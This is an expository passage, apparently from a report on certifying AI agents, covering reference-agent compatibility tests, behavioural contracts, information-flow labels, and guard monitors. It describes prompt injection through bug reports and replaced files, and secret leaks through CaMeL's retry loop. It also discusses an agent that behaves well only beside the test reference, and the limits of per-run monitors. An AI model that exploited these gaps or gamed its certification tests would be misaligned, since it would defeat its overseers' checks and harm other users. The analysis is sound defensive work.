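Here $B$ is the hardest braking of any reference car, $H$ is the longest stopping distance of any reference car, and $b_{\lim}$ is the hardest braking physically possible. The last term is the road available behind a car that brakes at $b_{\lim}$, which is 20 + 20 = 40 metres. Since $H$ is 50, the stricter mark is to brake no harder than 5 m/s² and stop within 50 metres. C passes, but A fails because it brakes at 6.5 m/s², and B fails because it needs 59 metres.

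The formula rests on another range of conventions, each pairing a maximum braking rate with a maximum stopping distance. The range runs from braking at no more than 5 m/s² and stopping within 60 metres to braking at up to 6⅔ m/s² and stopping within 50 metres. The reference and C fit the whole range, while A and B fit opposite ends of it.

The regulator could add either A or B to the seed. Adding A would set the mark at 6.5 m/s² and 50 metres, so A would pass and B would fail. Adding B would set it at 5 m/s² and 59 metres, so B would pass and A would fail. Both choices are safe, but the choice determines which manufacturer has to redesign its car, so the manufacturers are likely to lobby over it.

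### Robots that give way

The other case study is a simulated warehouse, where robots cross a grid of cells to reach their goals. The robots plan routes in the same way and differ only in their yielding zone, the nearby cells that make a robot stop when another robot occupies them. The zone can include or leave out each of eight cells, which gives 256 designs. A robot that yields waits a random number of steps, from one to three, before moving to a free cell, to reduce the chance that two robots wait for each other forever.

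Li and colleagues ran groups of four to six robots on three corridor maps, with 360 sets of starts and goals. A group failed if two robots collided or a run took more than ten times the length of its longest route. The time limit excludes robots that avoid collisions only because they never reach their goals.

Only 38 of the 256 designs were compatible with copies of themselves. These formed 96 maximal compatible sets, most of which were pairs, and the largest held five designs. The sets were small mainly because the designs yielded in different directions. Eighteen yielded to the left, sixteen to the right, and four to both sides. A robot that yields to the left and one that yields to the right will eventually collide, so no compatible set contains both kinds.

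Certifying products by testing each one with copies of itself is worrying, because a warehouse owner who bought two passing designs at random would probably find that they didn't work together.

The choice of reference made a large difference here too. Design 5 in the paper belonged to six maximal compatible sets and was the only design common to all of them. As the only reference, it admitted only itself. Adding design 2 left two of the six sets, with only designs 2 and 5 future-proof. Adding design 1 instead left only the set of five, so all five designs became future-proof. A regulator that added design 2 would therefore have had two future-proof designs instead of five, and could hardly have known this without first working out all the sets.

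### Why the record needs more than pass or fail

The theorems specify which agents deserve a certificate, but a developer still has to find out whether its agent is one of them, using only that agent and the reference agents. The paper therefore studies seed-only tests, which run the candidate with the reference agents and with copies of itself, then pass or fail it based on the results. If two agents produce the same results in every such run, the test must pass both or fail both.

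A sound test passes only future-proof agents, but it may reject some of them. Li and colleagues call the rejected future-proof agents the testing loss. A test that fails every agent is sound but has the largest possible loss.

If the record shows only whether a run was acceptable, a sound test may have to reject even a second copy of the reference. In the warehouse, every seed-compatible robot gets the same record, with no collisions and no timeouts. When the seed fits several conventions, some of these robots are future-proof and others aren't. The test can't distinguish them, so to be sound it must reject them all, including the copy.

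The braking cars show how a richer record helps. If the laboratory writes down only "no collision", then A, B and C look identical. If it writes down the gap in metres, three experiments identify any candidate exactly. When a candidate follows its own copy, the smallest gap is $20-20\tau$, which gives its reaction time. The two runs with the reference then give its braking rate. For a single reference car with braking rate $b^*$, let $d(x,y)$ be the smallest gap when $y$ follows $x$, and let $r$ be the reference. The paper's test passes a car $c$ if

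$$d(c,r)\ge d(r,r)\quad\text{and}\quad d(r,c)\ge\min\left(d(r,r),\;\frac{v_0^2}{2b^*}-\frac{v_0^2}{2b_{\lim}}\right)$$

With these numbers, both thresholds are 10 metres. A fails because it leaves the reference only 0.8 metres, B fails because it leaves itself only 1 metre behind the reference, and C passes with gaps of 10 and 12 metres. The pass mark therefore has to be 10 metres, even though a collision means a gap below zero. The test has no testing loss.

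Roughly, a candidate passes if it gives the reference no more trouble than another copy of the reference would, and copes with the reference about as well as that copy would. A similar rule would be a reasonable first pass mark for the maintenance agent, with notice periods, adaptation times and refused requests in place of metres. However, the paper proves the rule only for braking cars. It works there because each car can be described by two numbers, and it is clear whether raising or lowering each number makes the car safer.

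Some loss is unavoidable for general software agents, even if the certifier can read the code. Franco and Gershenson define a certification method as any procedure that never approves an unsafe agent, though it may run forever without approving a safe one. They prove that every such method fails to approve at least one safe agent, even among agents that always finish their work. A certifier can reduce testing loss by choosing better references or keeping better logs, but neither removes this limit.

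### Writing the rule down instead

In the release example, the regulator could have skipped the reference agents and published the rule "give 12 hours' notice, and be ready within 12". This is a behavioural contract, which states how each agent must behave when the others behave in certain ways. If the contract is well designed, any group whose members all comply is safe.

The best-known contract for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which comes from the driving-technology company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the legal duty to take reasonable care and turn five common-sense rules into mathematics. One of the rules is not to hit someone from behind. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the rear car at speed $v_r$ must keep at least this distance from the front car at speed $v_f$:

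$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\;v_r\rho+\frac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, $a$ is its maximum acceleration during that time, $b_r$ is its minimum braking rate afterwards, and $b_f$ is the front car's maximum braking rate. If the distance falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car must begin braking at $b_r$ or harder within $\rho$ seconds, and continue until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. It follows by induction that the rear car never hits the front car, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than $b_f$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm that no collisions occur in the lengthwise direction.

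With the reference car's numbers and no acceleration ($a=0$), the required distance is $50-200/b_f$ metres. The distance is 30 metres if the front car might brake at 10 m/s², and 20 metres, the gap in the earlier example, if nobody may brake harder than 6⅔ m/s². If $b_f$ has no limit, it is 50 metres, as though every car ahead were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that having no limit would stop traffic from flowing normally, so they want regulators to set the parameters.

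Even B would be allowed on the road under the contract. B reacts in 0.95 seconds, so it would have to keep 39 metres from the car in front, and at that distance it could safely follow A or a car braking as hard as possible. In the paper by Li and colleagues, the gap is the same for every car, so B cannot make up for its slow reactions by keeping a longer one.

Mobileye's paper also rejects an overly strict version of non-interference, in which a car may change lanes only when the gap is so large that nobody else has to adjust. This is a valid reading of the duty of care, but the car would block traffic. The no-agent baseline for the maintenance agent is too strict in much the same way.

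Contracts need careful drafting because their clauses can contradict each other. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car works out its response to each neighbour separately and then obeys the strictest limit. If the contract also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another. "Publish security fixes at once" and "never publish while a neighbour has an unpublished change" would conflict in the same way.

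Li and colleagues object that a contract commits everyone to one convention in advance, which is hard to do well for complicated tasks and too late for agents already in use, such as human drivers. A seed can include those agents or models of them, but it leaves the convention implicit, so a developer whose agent fails the test may not learn which unwritten rule it broke. For the maintenance agent, it would be sensible to write contracts for the few conflicts people already understand, such as conflicts over notice periods and request rates, and to use reference agents to look for the rest.

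### Existing tests against common conditions

Product standards already come close to this kind of testing, and a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) that covers solar inverters shows how well it can work. When a fault or a switch cuts off part of the electricity grid, solar inverters there may keep it live. This is called an unintentional island, and it can injure repair workers who think the line is dead. *A Primer on the Unintentional Islanding Protection Requirement in IEEE Std 1547-2018* (Narang, Gonzalez and Ingram, 2022) explains that each inverter must detect the island and disconnect within 2 seconds. A laboratory tests a single inverter under a deliberately difficult condition, matching the local load to the inverter's output so that the island could sustain itself.

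Many inverters detect an island by nudging the voltage or frequency and checking whether it shifts in response. If it does, the inverter is probably running alone. Several inverters using different methods can interfere with this check. A and B pose the same kind of risk on the road.

The evidence on inverters from different makers is mixed. One team connected inverters from three manufacturers to nearby points on a simulated distribution line and ran 244 tests. The longest island lasted 632 milliseconds, well within the 2-second limit. Another team simulated combinations of different detection methods, and some combinations allowed islands that lasted longer than the limit. Narang and colleagues conclude that nobody can test every possible combination.

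Electricity companies partly make up for this by checking individual sites. For example, if the inverters in a section of the grid could never supply its minimum load, an island there would collapse by itself, so the engineers don't need to know which inverter models are present. The IEEE test procedures also allow for checks at installation and periodically afterwards. Similarly, a package registry could add up the possible demand of all certified agents before it admitted another one. This check is crude, but it doesn't require testing every pair of agents.

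Car regulation has also moved towards references. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping came into force in January 2021, and the UN treaty record lists 57 parties. The regulation sets out situations such as another car cutting in, as well as minimum following distances. At 60 km/h, the minimum is 1.6 seconds of travel, or 26.7 metres, according to the copy of the 2021 text on Lexploria. The invented cars above leave only 1 second. With 1.6 seconds, they would be 32 metres apart, and B would stop almost 4 metres short of A. A common rule can therefore remove a clash without anyone having to identify it, although B would still hit a car that braked at 10 m/s².

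The regulation's benchmark for other conditions is a "competent and careful human driver". According to the European Commission's *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the regulation provides two mathematical driver models for three types of motorway event, to separate the crashes a system should avoid from those it couldn't. These models serve as the baseline, so a weak one would excuse avoidable crashes and an overcautious one would fail normal driving. When replayed in recorded near-crashes, one driver model of this kind crashed in three that the human drivers had escaped, while another generally braked much earlier than the humans did.

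IEEE Standard 2846 supplies the assumptions that a contract needs. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) asks, for instance, whether a developer must consider that someone might suddenly jump sideways into the road, or only what is reasonably foreseeable. The standard lists a minimum set of foreseeable behaviours that a car's safety model must take into account. It doesn't say how the car should then behave, and Li and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee that two cars that comply with it are safe with each other.

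UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, manufacturers will have to show that their system "poses no unreasonable risk" and monitor its performance continuously. Countries in one of the two underlying agreements will accept each other's approvals without further checks. That makes compatibility more important, because cars approved in different countries will share roads.

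### When the agents outgrow the reference

Nobody yet has a good method for choosing reference agents. In the braking example, a formula gives the closure, and in the warehouse example, a computer can check all 256 designs. For larger agent spaces, computing the closure is generally intractable, so a regulator would have to guess which references exclude the most conventions while keeping the useful agents.

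New designs can also undo an old certificate. The guarantee that certified agents are future-proof holds only while the agent space stays the same. If the regulator had issued its certificates when no car could brake harder than 6 m/s², a car following the hardest braker would have had 53.3 metres to stop in, and a car that needed 53 would have passed. If a manufacturer later built car A, which brakes at 6.5 m/s², A would work with the reference, but the unchanged older car would need about 2 metres more than it had behind A and would hit it.

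The regulator could prevent this crash by adding the older car to the seed, and A would then fail. This protects the existing certificate, but it also lets an old design prevent one with better brakes from being certified. The theory shows that the two cars conflict but does not determine which should take priority.

The outcome generator can also become outdated. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator which predicts accidents correctly for one way of driving may be wrong for another, because a new car might behave strangely and confuse human drivers in a way the simulator doesn't model. They also warn that developers can overfit a car to a fixed set of test scenarios. Developers could overfit an agent to a published reference agent in the same way.

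Both case studies are much simpler than the maintenance agent. They describe a car by two numbers and a robot by a choice of eight cells, whereas a language model can respond differently to every neighbour and vary from run to run. The theory can handle chance if the outcome generator returns every outcome above some likelihood, but the laboratory would still have to estimate those likelihoods from a limited number of runs.

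An agent that can recognise its neighbours creates a worse problem. For any well-behaved maintenance agent, there could be a second one that acts identically beside the reference or a copy of itself but overwrites the work of any other agent. The two produce the same results in every seed-only test, even if the laboratory records every command. If the agent space includes the second agent, a sound test therefore has to reject the first one too. The certifier can certify an agent this way only if it has other evidence that the agent doesn't treat the reference as a special case, which means looking at how the agent is built.

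## Showing non-interference from the design

Suppose a certifier suspects that the maintenance agent treats the reference agent as a special case. The certifier can write a rule against this by comparing two runs. In the first run, the neighbour in the repository is the reference agent. In the second, it is another company's agent, which makes exactly the same commits under a different name. If the maintenance agent keeps the neighbour's work in the first run but overwrites it in the second, it has broken the rule, because the name made the difference.

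Security researchers call a rule of this kind information-flow noninterference. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, trace it to a 1982 paper by Goguen and Meseguer. Engineers divide the system's inputs into protected ("high") and other ("low") inputs, and choose the outputs that matter. The system has the property if changing only the high inputs never changes those outputs. For any two runs $t$ and $t'$,

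$$\text{low}(t)=\text{low}(t')\;\Rightarrow\;\text{obs}(t)=\text{obs}(t')$$

In the example, the neighbour's name is the high input, the commits are low inputs, and $\text{obs}$ is what the agent does to the neighbour's work.

A single run cannot break this rule, because the rule requires runs to agree with each other. An inspector who has only the second log sees that the agent overwrote a commit, perhaps for a good reason. Clarkson and Schneider call such rules hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is true or false of a whole set of runs, and disproving this one takes two runs. An ordinary property, such as "never publish before the tests pass", can be checked on each run separately, so one bad run disproves it.

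The harness could enforce the rule about names by replacing each neighbour's name with a random identifier before the model reads the history. The model would then be unable to tell the two runs apart, whatever its weights contain. But it might still recognise the reference agent by its coding style, which the harness can't hide without hiding the code the agent has to merge.

### Labelling the maintenance agent

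For most inputs, hiding the data is too drastic, so designers attach labels to it and let ordinary code check the labels before each tool call. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the labels most often record integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (public or secret). The operator of the maintenance agent might label its data like this:

| Data | Integrity | Confidentiality |
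|---|---|---|
| The operator's instructions | Trusted | Public |
| Code of the published packages | Trusted | Public |
| Private repositories and upload keys | Trusted | Secret |
| Bug reports from strangers | Untrusted | Public |
| Packages and notices from the registry | Untrusted | Public |
| Confidential security reports from outside researchers | Untrusted | Secret |

Each tool then gets a condition:

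| Tool | Condition for a call |
|---|---|
| Read a file or a bug report | None |
| Download from the registry | The request contains nothing secret |
| Commit to a repository | The decision and the content are trusted |
| Publish a release | The decision and the content are trusted, and the content is public |

Text derived from two sources is labelled untrusted if either source is untrusted, and secret if either is secret. A more detailed labelling scheme lists who may read each text. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one file, and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both.

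The harness treats the model's context as one text, because nobody can reliably tell which part of it led to the next command. The agent starts with the operator's instructions, so its context is trusted and public. When it opens a stranger's bug report, the whole context becomes untrusted. If it then writes a fix and asks to commit it, the harness blocks the commit. This stops a prompt injection without the harness having to recognise it, but it also blocks fixes for honest reports. Most maintenance starts with a bug report, so an agent built this way would do very little of it.

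Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern (2023) is one way to avoid this problem. One model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The planner passes the bug report along using only a variable name.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which hides a piece of data from the planner only if reading it would make the context's label stricter. FIDES can also force the quarantined model to answer in a fixed format. If the answer must be one of eight package names, a hostile report can influence only that choice, which is three bits of information. The operator may decide that this is harmless and let the planner use the answer as trusted. A code fix has no such limit, because a hostile report could get almost anything written into it. Someone,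 such as a programmer who reviews the fix, has to vouch for it before the agent commits it.

### What FIDES and the LLMbda calculus prove

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that if only the secrets were changed, the same sequence of tool calls would still write the same things in public places. The property does not cover whether the secrets affected which calls the agent made.

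Suppose the maintenance agent has a release ready for Monday. It learns from a file in a private repository that the current version has a security hole, and publishes the release at once. The release contains nothing from the private file, so explicit secrecy holds, but an outsider who knows the usual schedule may guess that something is wrong. Costa and colleagues deliberately chose explicit secrecy, the weaker property, because they argue that full information-flow noninterference would in effect ban every public action after the agent had read anything secret.

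In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove the stronger kind of property for agents written in the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language they designed. Each value and each decision carries a label. If the program branches on a secret, everything it does in that branch counts as secret, so the interpreter would stop the early release. They checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The theorems are about the same interpreter that calls the language model.

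| | FIDES | LLMbda calculus |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | One planning loop, with any tools | Every program in the language, including agents that write and run code |
| Language model | Always gives the same answer to the same context | Draws its answers at random |
| Secrets copied into public outputs | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Secrets revealed by the choice of action | Possible | Ruled out, except through whether the run finishes |

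A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a difference between two runs does not prove interference. The guarantee therefore has to compare the probabilities of outcomes. Like most guarantees of this kind, it does not cover information leaked through termination. Such leaks are possible because the interpreter enforces the labels by stopping runs, and whether it stops a run can depend on a secret.

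Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ give the probabilities of each visible outcome for two values of the secret. Their totals can be less than 1, because some runs never finish. The theorem says that they are compatible, which means that some $\omega$ with a total of at most 1 satisfies

$$\mu(q)\le\omega(q)\quad\text{and}\quad\nu(q)\le\omega(q)\quad\text{for every outcome } q$$

With invented numbers for the early release:

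| What an outsider sees | No hole | Hole, agent A | Hole, agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release today | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Release on Monday | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Nothing, because the run stopped | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Both agents behave as in the first column when there is no hole. The secret stopped some of agent A's runs, but A still satisfies the definition, because $\omega$ can be 0.7 for one outcome and 0.3 for the other. The secret changed what agent B did, and B does not satisfy the definition, because $\omega$ would have to be at least 0.7 for both outcomes. The total would then be at least 1.4, which exceeds 1.

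Garby and colleagues first tried a definition that compares only the runs that finish, and found it wrong. Agent A would fail under that definition even though the secret's only effect was to stop runs, because all of its finished runs release today, compared with 70% when there is no hole.

The definition also limits the leak. Half the sum of the differences between $\mu$ and $\nu$ is at most the average probability that a run doesn't finish. For agent A, both figures are 0.15.

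An agent that leaks a little on each run can leak a lot by retrying. Garby and colleagues found this problem in CaMeL, an earlier design based on the dual-LLM pattern. CaMeL runs its label checks inside a retry loop that doesn't track labels, so an attacker can learn one bit of a secret from whether the checks blocked an attempt, then make the loop retry until the whole secret is out. They also found that CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch that runs. If a program sets a flag to "true" and changes it to "false" only when there is no hole, a hole leaves the flag at "true" and labelled public.

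The paper's own agent, Randori, has its retry loop inside the calculus. It tests its code on an artificial copy of its tools until the code works, and only then runs it on the real ones.

The theorems rest on assumptions that a certifier would have to check separately. They assume that every data source is part of the program, whereas the real registry is run by someone else. They also assume that the developer has labelled each source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. If the operator labels a folder of copied third-party code in its repository as trusted, the agent may follow a hostile comment in that folder without violating any theorem.

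### What the checks cost

Most measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office, banking and similar tasks and hides attacks in the data they read. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that writes its whole plan before it runs any tool. Ordinary code then checks the labels throughout the plan and rejects it if any step breaks the rules, and the planner can't try again. With the label checks on, attacks succeeded in none of the AgentDojo runs and in 0.2% of runs on a version where tasks span several requests, but the agent also completed far fewer tasks.

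| System | Tasks | Success with checks off | Success with checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA | AgentDojo, several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% |
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2, rerun by Garby and colleagues | AgentDojo banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |

Girrens and Wang attribute SPA's losses mainly to plans that pass untrusted data to an action requiring trusted data. The maintenance agent would lose its bug fixes for the same reason.

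SPA does handle one case that simpler designs miss. A hostile bug report that the agent saves can do damage a day later, when someone asks the agent to "fix the problem from yesterday". SPA stores the report with its label and shows the planner only a description of it. With the checks on, the agent still found the saved data needed for later requests in 89.9% of cases.

Randori did much better on the banking tasks. With its checks on, it completed 36 of 48 runs (75%) using GPT-5.2. The 48 runs cover only 16 different tasks, so the margin of error is about 19 percentage points. Randori can complete some tasks that its checks would otherwise block because the planner can write explicit exceptions, called endorsements, before seeing any outside data. Without endorsements, success fell from 75% to 62.5% for one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% for another.

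Endorsements also let two attacks through in 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. A maintenance agent told to "follow the upgrade steps in the registry notice" would be vulnerable in the same way. Labels can't separate a good notice from a bad one once the operator has told the agent to do whatever the notice says.

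Success rates against attacks can also overstate how much the labels contribute. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the plan would never include the tool the attacker needed, so the attack generally fails without any label check. A certifier should ask for the results on the other 47.

Some of the lost work may be recoverable. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that responds to a blocked call with a list of permitted ways to proceed, such as asking a person to approve that exact call, or reading the untrusted text in a temporary branch that returns one of a few fixed answers. The agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 guarded runs. These were controlled benchmarks with policies and approvers suited to the tasks, and a new operator would have to arrange its own.

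### Overloading the registry with permitted calls

The maintenance agent could overload the registry even if all of these proofs held. Suppose the operator tells it to check that all 2,000 dependencies are up to date, and it sends 200 requests a minute to a registry that can serve 100. Each request follows from a trusted instruction and contains nothing secret, so every label check passes, but the client that needs 60 requests a minute gets only a fraction of them.

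Labels record where data came from, but the harm in this case comes from how often the agent acts, so checking labels doesn't rule it out. The early release breaks information-flow noninterference but needn't hurt anybody. Proving either information-flow noninterference or the absence of harm therefore doesn't prove the other.

The harness can limit the rate with a counter, say 45 requests a minute. Kravchenko and colleagues' monitor supports such rules. It keeps a log of completed actions next to the labels, and operators can add their own calculations, such as a running total of money spent. The standard log counts only actions that succeed, but when the registry is partly broken, most requests fail and the retries cause the damage. For the registry, the counter therefore has to include failed attempts and cover the command line as well as the registry client.

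### Approved actions that add up to a violation

Many agent guards check one tool call at a time and treat a run as safe if they approved every step. McCullough showed in 1988 that combining secure parts does not always preserve their security properties. Two version numbers are enough to illustrate how this can happen.

Suppose a private file records whether the operator's software has a security hole. The agent tosses a coin to decide whether package A's new version number is odd or even. It then gives package B a number of the same parity if there is no hole, and of the opposite parity if there is one. Either number alone is random, so a guard that inspects each release separately finds nothing wrong, but the two numbers together reveal whether there is a hole.

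*Local Allow, Global Deny* studies two ways in which approved actions can break an overall policy. In one, the actions in a single run together exceed a limit. An agent based on the model Qwen3-30B was allowed to share a limited amount of a calendar. Each disclosure passed its own check, but the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the agent's purpose still allowed 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total allowed none, and it blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. An agent based on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

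The other kind of failure appears only when somebody compares runs. Suppose a scheduling assistant is allowed to reveal when its user is free but must not let the reasons for busy times affect what it offers. In one run, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other, the same busy slot holds a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both runs, so each offer is acceptable by itself. But the offer changed with the reason for the busy time, which the assistant was not permitted to use.

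Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will miss every violation of this kind. Any single run satisfies the rule, because it is consistent with itself. The monitor must therefore accept every run, including both runs in each pair that violates the rule.

They then asked nine language models to judge the scheduling runs step by step, in 30 trials each. Eight models never blocked a step of the violating runs. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in 3 of its 30 trials. That was probably general caution, because Kimi also blocked a step in 1 of 30 trials of a harmless version, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 2. When the same models saw both runs together, eight caught the violation every time, and Llama-4-Maverick caught it in 17 of 30 trials. The step-by-step judges had little chance of catching it because the evidence was in a run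 they hadn't seen. The six existing guard designs that the paper surveys have the same limitation, although it classified them from their published descriptions without running them.

The theorem leaves a certifier several options. A guard that is allowed false alarms can block every disclosure once the agent has read the private reasons, with the kind of drawbacks that SPA's results show. Better still, the operator can keep the private information out of the decision. A scheduling assistant that receives only the free and busy times cannot leak the reasons behind them, because it never receives them. Similarly, a separate program without access to the private repositories could choose the maintenance agent's release dates.

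A laboratory can also compare runs, but it needs many of them, because an agent that picks at random will sometimes make different offers even when its inputs are the same. Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 80 scheduling episodes and found no leak, which puts the leak rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. Their first analysis had reported a leak, but only because the comparison program counted a difference in wording between offers of identical slots. The specification therefore has to define which differences between outputs matter.

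### Guards outside the model

All these designs put the checks in ordinary code around the model, so the certifier has much less to trust. In *APPA*, the trusted parts are the monitor, the tool descriptions, the people or programs that may approve exceptions, and the registered programs that clean or relabel data. The model can propose anything, but it can't forge an approval. The monitor guarantees that any release that breaks the label rules has a recorded approval for that exact call. This is a weaker guarantee than information-flow noninterference for the whole agent.

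A certifier would still have to read the tool descriptions closely. Suppose the maintenance agent has a single command that builds a package from a private repository and uploads it. If the monitor checks only the agent's current label, it will allow the upload, because the agent hasn't read anything secret yet. The monitor has to check the label the agent will have after the command reads the repository.

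In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the agent can act only by writing programs in Haskell, whose type system tracks what a program may do. The type checker rejects a forbidden program before it runs. In the paper's example, an agent may add entries to a bibliography file only from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes to the file accepts only "trusted" entries, and only the function that fetches from DBLP can create them.

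The same method would fix the earlier problem of the contractor's forgotten key, where the agent bypassed a correctly proved registry client by using the command line. The agent would have no general command line, and the upload function would accept only packages from the operator's account. A key found in a configuration file would be ordinary text, which no upload function accepts. As usual, the restrictions would reduce the number of tasks the agent can complete. Garby and colleagues report that an implementation of this approach completed 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks without information-flow policies and 8 of 21 with them.

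Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, place such guards in an older engineering tradition. Critical systems may need a failure rate below one in a billion demands, which nobody can show by testing alone. Engineers normally get the remaining evidence from understanding how the system works inside, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning at present. They would therefore trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers can understand.

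Some guards are harder to certify because they rely on perception. A guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting others needs the positions of the other cars, which usually come from another neural network. Only some of the maintenance agent's guards have this problem. Ordinary code can count requests or compare a package name with a list. It can also check whether a release will break strangers' software by running whatever tests it can obtain from the packages that depend on it. But deciding whether a bug report is honest requires understanding the text, so that guard would probably be another language model, and the certifier would have to ask what makes it reliable.

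Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several different perception systems, guarding learned guards with simpler ones, and dividing the operating conditions into small, well-understood pieces. Different systems help only if they fail on different inputs. If an agent and its guard each fail independently once in 100 cases, both fail once in 10,000. If they share a base model and the guard misses half of the agent's failures, the guard fails to stop harm once in 200 cases.

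### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs that cover the agent's effects on the world as well as the software around it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call for three components. A world model describes mathematically how the agent's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the agent meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

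The paper's case for relying on the design starts from the weakness of testing. A malicious developer can hide a backdoor that is practically impossible to find without knowing the trigger. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but engineers with better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

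One objection is that the verifier's proofs apply only to the model of the world, and nobody can verify that the model matches the world. A precise specification can also leave out a harm that nobody thought of.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof about $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. This is correct, but a strong guarantee over many steps requires a very low error rate. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability is only 37%. It reaches 99.9% if the error rate is one in a million, but somebody has to establish that rate, presumably by observing the real registry and its users.

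Their second reply is that an AI system that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would itself need accurate predictions, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is more persuasive for deliberate takeovers than for the accidents that concern the registry, because the maintenance agent can break a stranger's product without predicting anything about it.

Third, they point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps a certifier, who can put the assumptions in the operating envelope and watch for violations, but the assumptions could still be false.

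The paper suggests that a model can account for human behaviour without predicting it, by listing everything people might do and requiring the proof to hold in each case. This works when the property can still be proved with a broad list. For example, a limit on the agent's own requests holds whatever the neighbours do, but a guarantee that no neighbour will ever be delayed can't be proved, because the neighbours might overload the registry themselves.

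Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals "speculative" in the 2025 revision of their report. But Dalrymple and colleagues let the verifier check an agent's outputs without understanding its weights, which is close to what a guard does. The two sides agree that testing alone is not enough, and disagree mainly about how much of the outside world anyone can model well enough to prove things about it.

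The work on the LLMbda calculus suggests that the answer depends on the claim. It has a precise specification and a machine-checked proof, and its secrecy guarantee holds whatever an attacker writes in the untrusted inputs. It manages this by proving something about labels and leaving harm out. A certifier could sort the claims about the maintenance agent in the same way:

| Claim | What a proof would need |
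|---|---|
| It uploads only to the operator's packages | A verified guard on every route to the registry |
| It sends at most 45 requests a minute | A verified counter on the same routes |
| A stranger's bug report affects only which of eight packages it works on | Correct labels, a verified interpreter, and human approval for any fix based on the report |
| No client loses more than 5 requests a minute compared with the reference agent | A model of the registry and its other users |
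| No release breaks a stranger's product | A model of software the operator has never seen |

Engineers can produce the first two proofs with ordinary software engineering. The third is possible if the operator accepts a slower agent. For the fourth, an engineer could prove a bound from the registry's capacity and an assumed level of demand, but the certifier would need measurements to check whether the assumption was reasonable. Engineers can't yet produce the fifth, so the certifier has to publish test releases and see what breaks.

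## Running the tests and counting failures

The certifier builds a private copy of the maintenance agent's surroundings so that testing a release can't break a real stranger's product. The copy contains the operator's repositories, a registry, some strangers' packages that depend on the operator's, the reference agent, and a few clients whose downloads the agent could slow down. Results from different runs can be added together only if nothing else differs between them.

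### Fixing what is under test

The certifier records the language model's version and sampling settings, the prompt, the harness, the tools, the keys and the permissions, and keeps them fixed until the last run. Song (2026) calls such a record a release manifest in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*. If the developer replaces the model, Song treats the result as a new release and repeats the tests, even if the operator has changed nothing.

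An agent with a memory can also change during testing, because by the tenth job it may have notes on the registry that it lacked at the start. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 240 testing practices, warns that an agent that retains state is not the same test article from one week to the next. The certifier can restore the same snapshot of the agent before each run. But if the operator will let the memory build up in use, a realistic run is a whole sequence of jobs, and the certifier can count that sequence only as one run.

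A recording of the laboratory registry that replays old answers in a fixed order fails as soon as the agent asks questions in a different order. Song recommends a stand-in that matches each request by its content and the current state of the test. For this agent, the stand-in must also slow down under load and sometimes fail, because otherwise the test can't show whether the agent would overload the registry.

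### Writing scenarios from the specification

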